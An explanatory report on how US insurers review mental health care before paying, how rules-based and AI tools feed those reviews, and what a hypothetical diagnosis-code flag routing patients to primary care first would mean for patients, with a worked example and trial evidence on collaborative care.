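# Insurer utilisation management and AI triage of mental health care in the United States

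## How US insurers review mental health care before they pay for it

Utilisation management is the set of methods a health insurer uses to check and limit the care it pays for. Most private insurers in the United States use it. So do Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and the private companies that run part of Medicare (the programme for people over 65 and some disabled people). For decades, staff did this work by telephone and fax. Software now does a growing share of it, and much of its input is a pair of codes, one for the patient's condition and one for the service. The same codes could help an insurer decide which patients see a mental health specialist and which go to primary care first.

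An insurer can review treatment at three points. Prior authorisation is approval that the clinician must obtain before giving a service if the plan is to cover it. In concurrent review, the insurer decides during treatment whether coverage should continue. In retrospective review, it assesses the treatment afterwards, once it has received the bill. Each time, the insurer checks for medical necessity, the clinical standard a service must meet for the plan to cover it. Insurers write their own criteria for medical necessity or take them from published instruments such as LOCUS, which scores a psychiatric patient on risk of harm, level of functioning and similar dimensions and converts the scores into a recommended level of care.

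### Which services need approval

Insurers decide which services to review in advance mostly by procedure code. Clinicians bill with CPT codes, five-character labels for services (96130 is a psychological testing evaluation), and hospitals also use revenue codes. Each insurer keeps a list of the codes that need approval. Among 14 Massachusetts insurers in 2024, the shortest list had 2,619 codes and the longest had 12,903, according to the Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Massachusetts Health Insurance Prior Authorization Practices* (2026).

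For mental health the lists look fairly alike. UnitedHealthcare's *Prior Authorization Code List* for its New York exchange plans, in force since 1 January 2026, includes:

- inpatient and residential psychiatric care
- partial hospitalisation (a day programme without an overnight stay) and intensive outpatient programmes (several hours of therapy on several days a week)
- psychological testing
- transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression
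- behaviour analysis, mostly for autistic children

The codes for ordinary psychotherapy, such as 90837 for an hour's session, are not listed there, so a patient can start weekly therapy with an in-network therapist without the insurer's prior approval. Members of the State of Tennessee's benefit plans also need no prior approval for most outpatient behavioral health care, except testing, electroconvulsive therapy and a few other treatments, according to the state's help page *Is preauthorization required for outpatient behavioral health*. Some psychiatric drugs do need approval. In Colorado, Kaiser Permanente requires it for esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have not relieved.

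Insurers usually don't review outpatient visits before paying for them, but they sometimes do. Massachusetts insurers received 39,660 requests in 2024 in a category the state calls outpatient behavioural health office visits. At one insurer, requests in that category covered 27 codes, so the category probably includes more than the standard therapy hour.

The lists of services that need approval also change, with some growing and others shrinking. Highmark added 19 codes from 1 March 2026, including some for partial hospitalisation and intensive outpatient care, according to its *Behavioral Health* notice to clinicians. The Ohio Department of Medicaid's *Ohio Medicaid Announces New Prior Authorization Standards to Strengthen Oversight* extends approval requirements to community mental health services, citing fraud and duplicated care. NFP's *Massachusetts Issues New Regulations and Guidance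 Limiting the Use of Prior Authorization* (2026) reports that, since 5 June 2026, insurers in Massachusetts may not require approval under state-regulated policies for outpatient substance use treatment or for drugs for serious mental illness.

The organisation that reviews mental health care is often different from the one named on the patient's insurance card. In a carve-out, a separate organisation manages a plan's mental health benefits, with its own staff, criteria and computer systems. It may be a sister company of the insurer, as in Massachusetts, where United Behavioral Health processes UnitedHealthcare's behavioural claims. It may also be a public body, as in California's Medicaid programme, where county mental health plans manage specialty mental health care. *Behavioral Health Information Notice No. 26-030* (2026), from the state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), restates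 that these plans must review whether this care is medically necessary.

### From the request to a decision

Suppose a psychologist wants a patient with generalised anxiety disorder to enter an intensive outpatient programme. The programme's staff check the patient's coverage and the code list, then file a request, usually through the insurer's web portal. The request contains an ICD-10 diagnosis code (here F41.1), the code for the programme, the number of days and, normally, clinical records such as an assessment and a treatment plan.

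Software reviews requests first. It can check whether the form is complete and whether the service needs approval, and it may compare the request with clinical criteria. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, draws on interviews with state agencies, insurers, software vendors and others. Interviewees whose tools make decisions said that the tools either approve a request or pass it to a clinician, and that a human makes every clinical denial. One state's system, though, automatically rejects requests for administrative reasons, such as a missing document, with an instruction to resubmit.

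A request that the software does not approve typically goes to a nurse or, in mental health, a licensed therapist, who checks the records against the criteria. This reviewer can usually approve the request but must send a proposed refusal to a physician or psychologist. Massachusetts requires the person who refuses a request to hold a licence in the relevant specialty, but not every programme has such a rule. At about this stage, the insurer may offer a peer-to-peer review, a call in which the treating clinician defends the treatment to a clinician working for the insurer. Some insurers hold the call before they decide, and others only afterwards.

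If the insurer refuses the programme, approves fewer days or ends coverage, its decision is called an adverse determination and gives the patient rights to notice and appeal. A Massachusetts insurer must then explain in writing which criteria it applied, why the medical evidence does not meet them and how to appeal. The patient or clinician first appeals to the insurer. If that fails and the dispute is over medical judgement, an independent organisation can conduct an external review. Under federal rules, patients in most private plans have 180 days to file the internal appeal and four months after losing it to request an external review. Urgent cases are decided more quickly.

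Insurers rarely approve care indefinitely. Carolina Complete Health, a Medicaid plan in North Carolina, initially approves up to 12 days of a mental health intensive outpatient programme within 30 calendar days. For more days, the programme has to apply again and show that the patient still needs that level of care. At that review, the patient's progress is evidence that the treatment works, but it can also be the reason to move them to less intensive care.

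Disputes continue after treatment. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Report on the Limited Scope Market Conduct Examination of UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company* records 102 disputes that mental health and substance use providers brought in 2022. The stated reason was lack of information in 65 of them and unmet medical necessity criteria in three. The company fully reversed its decision in 45 cases and partly reversed it in six. These disputes were far more often about paperwork than clinical disagreement, though the figures cover only one insurer in one state.

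### Rules, predictive models and language models

"Automated review" covers software that works in different ways. The oldest kind follows fixed if-then rules written by people (if the diagnosis is on this list and the service is on that one, approve the request; otherwise, refer it). The same request always gets the same answer, so anyone who can see the rule can easily predict the outcome. An error in the rule also repeats every time the rule applies. A patients' advocate told MACPAC that a coding mistake in one state's algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people.

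A predictive model estimates a probability from past cases. One insurer described such a product, from the vendor Cohere, in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators. The product looks for patterns in earlier authorisations that clinicians reviewed, estimates how likely a new request is to be medically necessary, and approves it if the probability passes a set threshold. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on an insurer's old decisions treats wrongful denials as correct answers.

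Insurers and state agencies use language models and related tools to turn faxed records into searchable data, summarise clinical notes and draft letters. These uses can influence a coverage decision without making it. A physician who reads a summary instead of the full record may begin with an idea of the right answer, which is why Mello and colleagues doubt that a human signature on each denial is much protection. Text tools can also be combined with fixed rules, as in Cohere's product, which extracts facts from text and then applies the rules to them.

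NAIC's survey is the best available count of how many insurers use such tools. Ninety-three companies answered a request that 16 states sent out in October 2024, with replies due in January 2025, and 78 of them (84%) used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. "Somewhere" includes marketing and fraud detection. NAIC also left fixed rules out of its definition, so the figure omits the kind of automation that MACPAC found most common in Medicaid. The shares for reviewing care come from the 76 companies that sell individual policies, and they mix actual use with plans and exploration:

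| Purpose | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation management in general | 54 (71%) | 40 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Deciding whether a service needs approval | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |

NAIC asked about reviewing requests "for denial", and several companies added that a human makes the final decision, so the last row does not show that four insurers let software refuse care unaided. The regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), shows a similar gap between approvals and denials for employer policies, with 47 against 7 for small employers and 45 against 5 for large ones.

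Mental health is less prominent than general medicine in these answers. Of the 52 companies in the approval row, 49 named outpatient medical care and 24 named outpatient behavioural care. Six of the nine companies in the denial row named behavioural care.

These counts are rough. One table shows 18 companies already using AI for prior authorisation across all their business, while another shows 29 already using it for approvals in the individual market alone. Mello and colleagues cite 37% of insurers as using AI for prior authorisation, but that share matches the 18 companies plus the 16 that expected to start within a year. The answers are also almost two years old, and every group that MACPAC interviewed expected use to grow.

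### Who regulates which plans

State commissioners could order that survey because they regulate the insurance policies that individuals buy and that employers buy for their staff. A few states have also passed laws on AI in these reviews. But many employers self-fund their plans, which means they pay the claims themselves and often hire an insurer only to administer them. The federal law ERISA governs these plans, the US Department of Labor enforces it, and state insurance law largely does not apply to them. Two people with the same insurer's logo on their cards can therefore have different protections if they work for different employers.

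The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the rules for Medicaid, and state agencies run the programme, largely through contracts with private managed care plans. Federal regulations forbid Medicaid payers to deny a service arbitrarily because of a patient's diagnosis, which is directly relevant to any use of diagnosis codes to sort patients. The regulations also require someone with appropriate expertise to make managed care decisions, but they do not mention automation, and no equivalent requirement applies where the state pays clinicians directly. In June 2026, MACPAC recommended that CMS close both gaps.

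CMS alone oversees coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member. These plans may use algorithms, but CMS tells them in its guidance not to deny care based only on a prediction and to consider the patient's history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review medical necessity decisions, according to the summary of the rule in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The federal parity law, which bars stricter limits on mental health care than on medical care, covers most private plans and Medicaid managed care but not Medicare.

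### The first public denial figures

A 2024 CMS rule, CMS-0057-F, covers insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace under the Affordable Care Act. They had to publish their 2025 approval rates, denial rates and response times for these reviews by 31 March 2026. The rule also requires them to give a specific reason for each denial. In Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care, it cuts the deadline for a standard decision from 14 days to seven, starting in 2026.

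The health policy organisation KFF collected the results from 14 large insurers with about 71 million enrollees. These are the averages in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026):

| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Urgent requests denied | 10% | 12% | 16% |
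| Appealed standard denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median response, standard | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median response, urgent | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

Denial rates vary widely between insurers. In the marketplace, GuideWell denied 3% of standard requests and Centene denied 25%. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most of them, so a low denial rate doesn't prove that it is lenient. Insurers did not have to publish the number of requests or use a common template, and their figures can be hard to reconcile. In April, KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) quoted a 95% approval rate for Medicare Advantage from UnitedHealthcare's website. In the August analysis, UnitedHealthcare's parent company denied 17% of standard requests in the same market.

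The overturn rates also need careful reading because they cover only denials that were appealed. Few people appeal, and patients with strong cases may be more likely to do so. Medicare Advantage's 67% may also be partly due to its appeals process. When a plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the plan a reason to review the appeal carefully. The other two markets have no such automatic review. The median decision time of one day means that half the requests took longer, and insurers don't have to report how much longer.

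The figures don't show how often insurers approve mental health care, because each insurer reports one rate for all services together. A single rate can hide even a large change in mental health approvals. In Massachusetts, which did collect a breakdown, insurers approved 86.2% of all requests in 2024 and 94.8% of those for behavioural health office visits. But those visits made up only 2.5% of requests, compared with 32% for radiology. If insurers had refused every request for a behavioural health office visit, the overall approval rate would have fallen only to about 84%.

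Much mental health care is also missing from the federal figures. They exclude prescription drugs. There are no public figures for self-funded plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance. KFF left out limited-benefit Medicaid plans, which include many mental health carve-outs. Santa Cruz County's *Required Authorization Reporting Metrics*, for instance, reports separately on the California county's own behavioural health services. Routine therapy seldom needs prior approval, so if an insurer pays for it and challenges it months later, the challenge is not counted in the insurer's published denial rate.

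## How a diagnosis code could send a patient to primary care first

An insurer could also use a diagnosis code to steer a patient without refusing any care. If the code suggested a mild or common condition, software would apply a primary-care-first rule, under which the plan would cover a visit to a family doctor but would cover a psychiatrist or psychologist only if that doctor referred the patient. No public source documents a US insurer doing exactly this in mental health care, but the parts all exist separately, and a few payers have come fairly close.

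### The routing, step by step

When a patient asks to see a psychiatrist, the insurer may get a diagnosis code from another clinician's referral, the claim for an earlier visit, or an intake form. On an intake form, a receptionist or chatbot has picked the code from the patient's own account.

Software then compares the code with a list. This is a diagnosis-code flag, a rule or model output that changes how the insurer handles the request. A code alone is crude, so the insurer would probably combine it with claims history, such as past admissions, emergency visits and prescriptions. A simple (and invented) rule for adults might be:

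- Psychiatric admission in the past two years, or a prescription for lithium or an antipsychotic: see a specialist.
- Code for generalised anxiety disorder (F41.1) or mild depression (F32.0), with no such history: see a primary care doctor first.
- Anything else: a nurse or therapist reads the request.

A predictive model would replace the list with a score and two cut-offs. With either method, the insurer decides how many requests a human reads, and each additional request takes staff time.

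Some patients sent to primary care will need a specialist, so the design needs a way to redirect them. The plan could let the family doctor refer them without any review, or it could repeat a symptom questionnaire after four weeks. Otherwise, the software's initial routing stands until the patient complains or becomes ill enough to be given a different diagnosis code.

The same data could also direct people to specialists. Changaris and Niameh's (2026) review, *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, describes tools that detect mental health needs standard questionnaires missed, and others that identify referrals nobody followed up.

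### The nearest real arrangements

The closest current example from a private insurer is UnitedHealthcare's referral rule for its Medicare Advantage HMO plans, although it exempts mental health providers (*Referral requirements for Medicare Advantage HMO/HMO-POS plans*, 2025). Since January 2026, most members of these plans have needed a primary care referral before seeing a cardiologist, a neurologist or various other specialists. Each referral must include a diagnosis code, but the company's guide for clinicians, *Medicare Advantage referrals*, describes the code as "informational only". UnitedHealthcare accepts every referral as the doctor enters it, and has so far put off refusing payment when a referral is missing. So a doctor still decides who goes on to a specialist.

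California's Medicaid programme, Medi-Cal, came closer, without any AI. Its county mental health plans work alongside separate managed care plans, which cover physical health. From 1997 until the end of 2021, the California Code of Regulations' *Medical Necessity Criteria for MHP Reimbursement of Speciality Mental Health Services* set three conditions for adults to get outpatient specialty care from the county. The patient needed a diagnosis from an approved list, and either a significant impairment or a reasonable probability of significant deterioration. The condition also had to be one that "would not be responsive to physical health care based treatment". The Code's definition, *Physical Health Care or Physical Health Care Based Treatment*, covers care from general medicine, family practice and similar fields, which for most patients meant primary care.

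A state policy letter, the California Department of Health Services' *Medi-Cal Managed Care Plan Responsibilities Under the Medi-Cal Specialty Mental Health Services* (2000), set out how patients were supposed to move between the county and their managed care plan. The county could refer a patient back to the plan, which had to cover whatever mental health care a primary care doctor could competently give. If the diagnosis was uncertain, the plan had to send the patient to the county. The county and the plan also had to agree on a procedure for settling disputes, and the patient was to keep receiving care during a dispute.

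The approved list included mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders and most personality disorders, so the diagnosis alone probably excluded few adults with common conditions. The other two criteria, which required a clinician's judgement, must have accounted for most exclusions.

California has since dropped the list, as Optum San Diego explained to clinicians. Under the current rules, in the California Department of Health Care Services' *Criteria for Medi-Cal member access to the Specialty Mental Health Services* (2026), access depends on impairment, and the disorder need only be suspected. The department says that Medi-Cal patients who are not yet in treatment answer a scored questionnaire, and their score determines which of the two systems assesses them.

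Companies already sell health plans much of the software for this. Pager Health's *Personalized Behavioral Health Care with AI* advertises an agent that combines standard depression and anxiety questionnaires with the member's benefits, then directs the member to a therapist, a digital programme or a nurse. Outside mental health, insurers also use diagnoses to identify members early. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that Sun Life uses an AI service to find people with cancer and other costly conditions and connect them with clinical trials. The nearest reported case in mental health is at Kaiser Permanente, where staff object to algorithmic triage (Romeo, *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients*, 2026).

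### Why an insurer might want it

A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson, quoted in Cardiovascular Business' *It’s about to get harder for many Medicare patients*, defended the company's referral rule by saying that more contact with primary care can lead to earlier diagnosis and better management of chronic illness. Physicians' groups have objected. In *UnitedHealthcare releases info on PCP referrals*, the Indiana medical association (ISMA) complains of new paperwork and staff training, and warns that the company could extend the rule to plans that now let members choose specialists freely.

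In mental health, the best argument for such a rule is that there are too few specialists. If every patient with mild anxiety books a psychiatrist, a patient with psychosis waits longer. The policy brief *Insurer Ownership of Care and the Behavioral Health Bottleneck* cites federal reports of long waits, inaccurate directories and limited access to psychiatrists and therapists in Medicare Advantage. AJMC's commentary *How Health Systems Can Rebalance Behavioral Health Access* (2026) argues instead that there is now "an abundance of access" and that the difficulty is matching patients to suitable clinicians. But it also describes care managers struggling to find out who on a long list is accepting new patients, a problem that can seem much like scarcity to the patient.

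Speed is another reason. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Five major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* that in October 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers promised faster, electronic prior authorisation in their self-funded plans. A flag that sent obvious cases straight to a specialist would help meet such a promise and leave staff more time for unclear cases.

Insurers also have a financial reason to send patients to primary care first, since a few visits to a family doctor usually cost a plan less than a course of specialist treatment. Vendors sell to insurers partly on that basis. Counsel Health, which offers AI-assisted primary care supervised by physicians, tells health plans that it resolves 96% of members' concerns without further care. That figure does not show how many of those members should have had further care.

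The incentive is strongest where the insurer receives a fixed payment per member, because it can keep much of what it does not spend. In Medicare Advantage, the payment also rises when clinicians record certain diagnoses, including many mental health conditions. The policy brief on insurer ownership argues that a plan therefore gains quickly from recording depression and pays for treatment later. A primary care visit could provide the diagnosis while the plan delays paying for a specialist. The brief's argument is based on the payment rules, and it does not measure how plans treat patients.

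California's old system created a different conflict, because the managed care plan and the county each saved money when the other took the patient. The plan received a fixed payment for physical care and basic mental health care, while the county had separate funds for specialty care. This conflict may be one reason the state required a dispute procedure.

A fixed payment can also give a plan a reason to provide mental health care, since the plan pays for the hospital stay if a patient gets worse. *Linking Insured Adults to Behavioral Health Care* (2025) evaluated a digital platform that connects primary care practices and their commercially insured patients with outpatient mental health care. Total medical costs were lower for members at the 735 practices that adopted the platform than for members at 516 others. The study was not randomised, and the practices that adopted the platform may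 have differed in other ways. The result is still evidence that insurers can save money by connecting members with mental health care, though an insurer has to keep a member long enough to collect the savings.

### What a diagnosis code leaves out

Clinicians put diagnosis codes on claims to get paid, and every Medi-Cal claim needs one, even before anyone knows what is wrong. According to San Francisco's *FAQ Medical Necessity Questions Related to CalAIM for NonHospital Outpatient SMHS* (2024), county clinicians in California may use Z03.89, a code for observation of a suspected condition, until they reach a diagnosis. A flag based on Z03.89 therefore uses almost no information about the patient.

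The official coding rules widen the gap. Under CDC's *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026), a clinician in an outpatient office must not code a diagnosis described as "probable", "suspected" or "rule out", and should code the symptoms or whatever else is certain. The guidelines state that a diagnosis may take two or more visits. Hospitals follow the opposite rule for inpatients and code a condition still suspected at discharge as if the patient had it. A diagnosis that a psychiatrist only suspects can therefore be left off an office claim but recorded as established on a hospital claim.

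Outpatient clinicians also leave out conditions that have resolved, though they may add a history code if the past illness affects current care. Suicidal thoughts have their own code, R45.851, which appears only if someone enters it. UnitedHealthcare's referral form has room for two diagnosis codes, which can't show that a patient has already tried three antidepressants or has stopped going to work.

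This could go wrong for people with bipolar disorder, who have periods of depression and periods of abnormally high mood. Their depression looks much like anyone else's. A family doctor might write "depression, rule out bipolar disorder" in the notes and refer the patient to a psychiatrist. The coding rules allow only the depression to be coded, so the referral carries F32.A (depression, unspecified). The flag could then send the patient back to primary care, quite possibly to the same doctor who had asked for a second opinion.

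Bipolar disorder often goes undiagnosed, even in psychiatric care. *Depression diagnoses following the identification of bipolar disorder* (2010) cites a study of psychiatric outpatients in which 25.6% of those with bipolar I (the form with full mania) and 50.5% of those with bipolar II (with milder highs) had no bipolar diagnosis. The same paper reports that about 0.2% of people in most private claims databases are treated for bipolar disorder, compared with lifetime rates of 0.8% to 5.1% in population surveys. Missed diagnoses explain only part of that difference, because the surveys include people who are not in treatment and fewer than half of people with the disorder have private insurance.

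In *Polarity of the First Episode and Time to Diagnosis* (2009), a study of hospital patients with bipolar I, a quarter waited five years or more after their first major episode for the right diagnosis. Patients whose first episode was depression waited twice as long as those whose first episode was mania. *Exploring factors of diagnostic delay for patients with bipolar disorder* (2020) cites delays of up to 10 to 15 years. It also cites an association of self-harm and suicide with bipolar disorder that is untreated or treated with antidepressants.

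Claims history is of limited help here. A lithium prescription would be a strong signal, but an undiagnosed patient is unlikely to have one. The insurer's claims also leave out therapy the patient paid for in cash and care covered by a previous insurer. If a carve-out company manages the mental health benefits, the medical insurer may not have those claims either.

### Choosing what the model predicts

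An insurer that uses a predictive model instead of a list has to choose an outcome for the model to predict. The insurer wants to know who needs a specialist, but claims databases don't record that. It could use future cost, a later psychiatric admission, or whether similar patients saw a specialist in the past. These are easy to count, but they all depend partly on who managed to get care.

The best-known example of this problem is from general medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted future costs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. They had worse access to care, so less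 money was spent on treating them, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that fixing this would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and later developed a fairer and more accurate version, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. The algorithm also offered people something extra, whereas a primary-care-first flag would withhold something. But the same mechanism could easily affect such a flag. A patient who rang a dozen therapists, found none with an opening and gave up has generated no bills, so a model trained on cost would rate that patient as low need. Checking the data more carefully would not help. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost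 would have passed the usual tests of validity because it was measured well, even though it was the wrong quantity to use.

Psychiatric admission is a closer measure of need, but it misses people who are very ill at home and people whom good treatment has kept out of hospital. A better but more expensive method would be to have psychiatrists assess a random sample of requests without seeing the software's recommendations. The insurer could train the model on their judgements and use a second sample to estimate how often the flag was wrong.

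### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an insurer receives 10,000 requests to see a specialist, and 1,500 of those patients need one. The flag detects 80% of the 1,500 and correctly sends 70% of the other 8,500 to primary care.

The flag then identifies 1,200 of the 1,500 patients who need a specialist and misses 300. It sends 6,250 people to primary care, 5,950 of them correctly. The 300 sent there wrongly are 20% of the patients who needed a specialist but 4.8% of everyone sent to primary care, so the insurer could truthfully announce that the flag was right about 95% of the people it sent there.

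With *p* for the share who need a specialist, *s* for the share of them the flag detects and *c* for the share of the others it correctly sends to primary care, the insurer's figure is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)c}$$

while the patients' figure is just $1-s$. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Sent to primary care | Sent wrongly | As a share of those sent | As a share of those who need a specialist |
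|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,250 | 300 | 4.8% | 20% |
| Flag detects 60% of need | 6,550 | 600 | 9.2% | 40% |
| Flag detects 90% of need | 6,100 | 150 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Flag correctly sends 90% of the others to primary care | 7,950 | 300 | 3.8% | 20% |
| 500 patients need a specialist | 6,750 | 100 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 3,000 patients need a specialist | 5,500 | 600 | 10.9% | 20% |

In the fourth row, the same 300 people go to the wrong place, and the insurer's error rate falls from 4.8% to 3.8% only because the insurer has added 1,700 correct decisions to the total. In practice the inputs also change together, since lowering the cut-off so that the flag catches more of the patients in need will normally send more of the others to specialists too.

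The harm to the 300 depends partly on how quickly primary care doctors recognise them. Suppose the doctors recognise half of them after four weeks and the other half after 26. Together the 300 lose 600 + 3,900 = 4,500 weeks, an average of 15 weeks each. Averaged over all 6,250 people sent to primary care, the delay is about five days, which would look harmless in a report.

Those 4,500 weeks have to be weighed against the time the flag can save other patients. Suppose all the requests arrive at once and the plan's specialists can take 250 new patients a week. Without the flag, they need 40 weeks to see everyone, and the average wait is 20 weeks. With it, they start with 3,750 patients and finish in 15 weeks, with an average wait of 7.5 weeks (ignoring those who come back later from primary care). The 1,200 patients whom the flag correctly identified wait 12.5 weeks less on average, or 15,000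 weeks less in total. On these numbers the flag does more good than harm, at least if one week of waiting is as bad as another. If the specialists already had free appointments, nobody would gain any time and the 300 would still lose theirs. The case for the flag therefore depends heavily on how scarce specialists are in that network, as well as on how accurate the flag is.

### Why a rerouted patient may not count as a denial

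CMS now requires some insurers to publish their denial rates for prior authorisation requests. A patient whom an app directs to a family doctor may never have made such a request. If a clinician made one but withdrew it after the insurer suggested primary care, the insurer may have no denial to report. The insurer processes the visit to the family doctor as an ordinary paid claim.

UnitedHealthcare's referral system can keep a patient from seeing a specialist without using an algorithm. The company neither approves nor denies referrals, and it does not track how individual doctors use them. If a doctor decides that a patient doesn't need the specialist, there is no referral to count.

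In the worked example, an insurer that approved all 3,750 requests for a specialist and left rerouted patients out of the count could report a denial rate of zero. If it counted each rerouted patient as a denial, the rate would be 62.5%. If the insurer does not treat rerouting as an adverse determination, whether or not the law does, it sends no denial letter, and the patient may not know there is anything to appeal. These patients would also be missing from the overturn rate.

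An insurer could look for the 300 patients in its own claims by tracking everyone it sent to primary care and recording who later saw a specialist or went into hospital, and how many weeks it took. The CMS reporting rule does not require this. The count would still miss patients who gave up seeking care.

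## What happens to patients treated in primary care first, or made to wait

In the worked example, the flag correctly sent 5,950 people to primary care, along with 300 others who needed a specialist. How either group fares depends largely on what the practice can offer. Dozens of randomised trials have tested one well-staffed way to treat mental illness in primary care, and for depression it works somewhat better than ordinary treatment. But few American patients receive it, and requiring people to see a family doctor first does not make it more available.

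### Collaborative care

In collaborative care, three professionals treat the patient together. The primary care doctor stays in charge and prescribes any drugs. A care manager, often a nurse or social worker, contacts the patient regularly, tracks symptoms with a standard questionnaire and may provide a short course of therapy. A psychiatrist advises them both, often without meeting the patient, and suggests a change of treatment if the scores don't improve. *Integrated approaches to geriatric mental disorders*, a review of care for older people, credits a trial called IMPACT with pioneering the model. It also cites pooled results in which the odds of remission from depression were 1.74 times as high as in usual care. If 25% of patients reached remission in usual care, about 37% would do so in collaborative care.

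The largest analysis of individual patients' data shows a smaller benefit than that might suggest. Schillok, Gensichen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care*, found 74 eligible randomised trials and obtained data from 35 of them, covering 20,046 adults. After four to six months, patients in collaborative care were 0.20 standard deviations less depressed than those in usual care (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.26). Usual care is also treatment, so this difference is only the benefit that collaborative care added. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient in collaborative care would be less depressed than one in usual care about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if collaborative care added nothing. The advantage lasted for the first two years.

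Schillok and colleagues also found that structured psychotherapy and the involvement of family or friends were the programme features most strongly associated with improvement. Symptom tracking and closer links between services had weaker associations. The researchers had not planned this analysis in their protocol, and it compares whole programmes that differed in many ways. Trials of more intensive programmes were also more likely to share their data. Still, the analysis suggests that a practice needs someone who can provide therapy as well as someone to track symptoms.

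There is less evidence on anxiety. Muntingh, van der Feltz-Cornelis and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative care for anxiety disorders in primary care*, pooled seven trials with 2,105 patients and found an effect of 0.35 standard deviations across all anxiety disorders and 0.59 for panic disorder. Three of the trials reported separate results for generalised anxiety disorder (F41.1 in the invented routing rule). The largest found a benefit of 0.49. The other two each found 0.13, which could easily be chance, but these trials were so small that their confidence intervals also include 0.49. Collaborative care probably helps people with generalised anxiety, but three trials are too few to be very sure.

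Some patients with more serious conditions also do well in primary care. The SPIRIT trial enrolled 1,004 adults at 24 clinics in Arkansas, Michigan and Washington that had no psychiatrist or psychologist on site. All had screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder or both. Half received collaborative care, with a psychiatrist advising the clinic remotely. The rest were referred to psychiatrists and psychologists who treated them by video. Both groups improved, and Psychiatric News (2021) reports that collaborative care was as effective as referral over one year.

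So some of the 300 patients whom the flag wrongly sent to primary care might do well there, if the practice had this kind of help. But SPIRIT found its patients through screening, not diagnosis codes. Severe, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinical Predictors of Engagement in Teleintegrated Care and Telereferral Care* that clinic staff screened patients for PTSD and bipolar disorder if they had scored high on a depression questionnaire. In both groups, a psychiatrist then assessed patients by video and made the diagnosis. The bipolar patient whose referral carried only F32.A (unspecified depression) would therefore have had a reasonable chance of the right diagnosis in SPIRIT. The trial also had no usual-care group, so it can't show how much either treatment helped.

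In the one trial here of people with psychosis, extra support in primary care did not clearly improve quality of life. *The effectiveness of a primary care-based collaborative care model* reports on 198 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or other psychoses at 39 English general practices. Half the practices offered a year of coaching and help with coordinating care. Quality-of-life scores hardly changed in either group, and the adjusted difference between them was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.31). The trial enrolled only people who had little or no contact with specialist services, so it does not show how acutely ill patients would fare.

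### What a referral rule leaves out

A primary-care-first rule does not provide a practice with a care manager or a psychiatrist to advise it, and most practices probably have neither. Axios' *Insurers warm to behavioral health in primary care* describes an analysis by the consulting firm Milliman, which found that about 59 of every 100,000 commercially insured Americans, or one in 1,700, received collaborative care in 2023. After Medicare adopted billing codes for this care in 2017, the number of commercially insured patients receiving it rose from about 1,650 in 2018 to nearly 36,600 in 2023, but a handful of cities accounted for much of the national growth. In Madison, Wisconsin, the rate was 1,524 per 100,000. An insurer could plausibly send a patient in Madison to a practice with a care manager, but in most places the patient would probably see only the doctor.

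*Collaborative Care Versus Consultation Liaison for Patients With Depression or Anxiety Disorders* (Curth, Bjørkedal and colleagues, 2025) reports two Danish trials, which enrolled 389 people with depression and 302 with anxiety disorders. The trials compared collaborative care, in which patients had about nine sessions with a care manager over four months, with an arrangement in which psychiatrists and care managers advised the family doctor on request but did not treat the patient. Most collaborative care patients began with cognitive behavioural therapy.

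After 18 months, the depressed patients in collaborative care scored 4.4 points lower on a standard depression scale, just over the four points that the researchers had set as clinically relevant. The anxious patients scored 1.2 points lower on an anxiety scale, a difference that could be due to chance, although collaborative care had produced better results at six months. The 18-month results are less certain than the six-month ones because about 40% of the participants in both trials did not complete the main questionnaire, and the researchers used statistical estimates for the missing scores.

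Even the comparison group's doctors could call a psychiatrist for advice, which a referral rule alone does not provide. Their depressed patients also had about seven times as many contacts with private psychologists, who are in short supply in Denmark. If an insurer sends people to primary care to save specialists' time, paying for care managers may save more of it than the rule does. In the AIMS Center's *Improving Mental Health in Primary Care Clinics*, the SPIRIT team similarly calls collaborative care a more efficient use of scarce specialists than referral.

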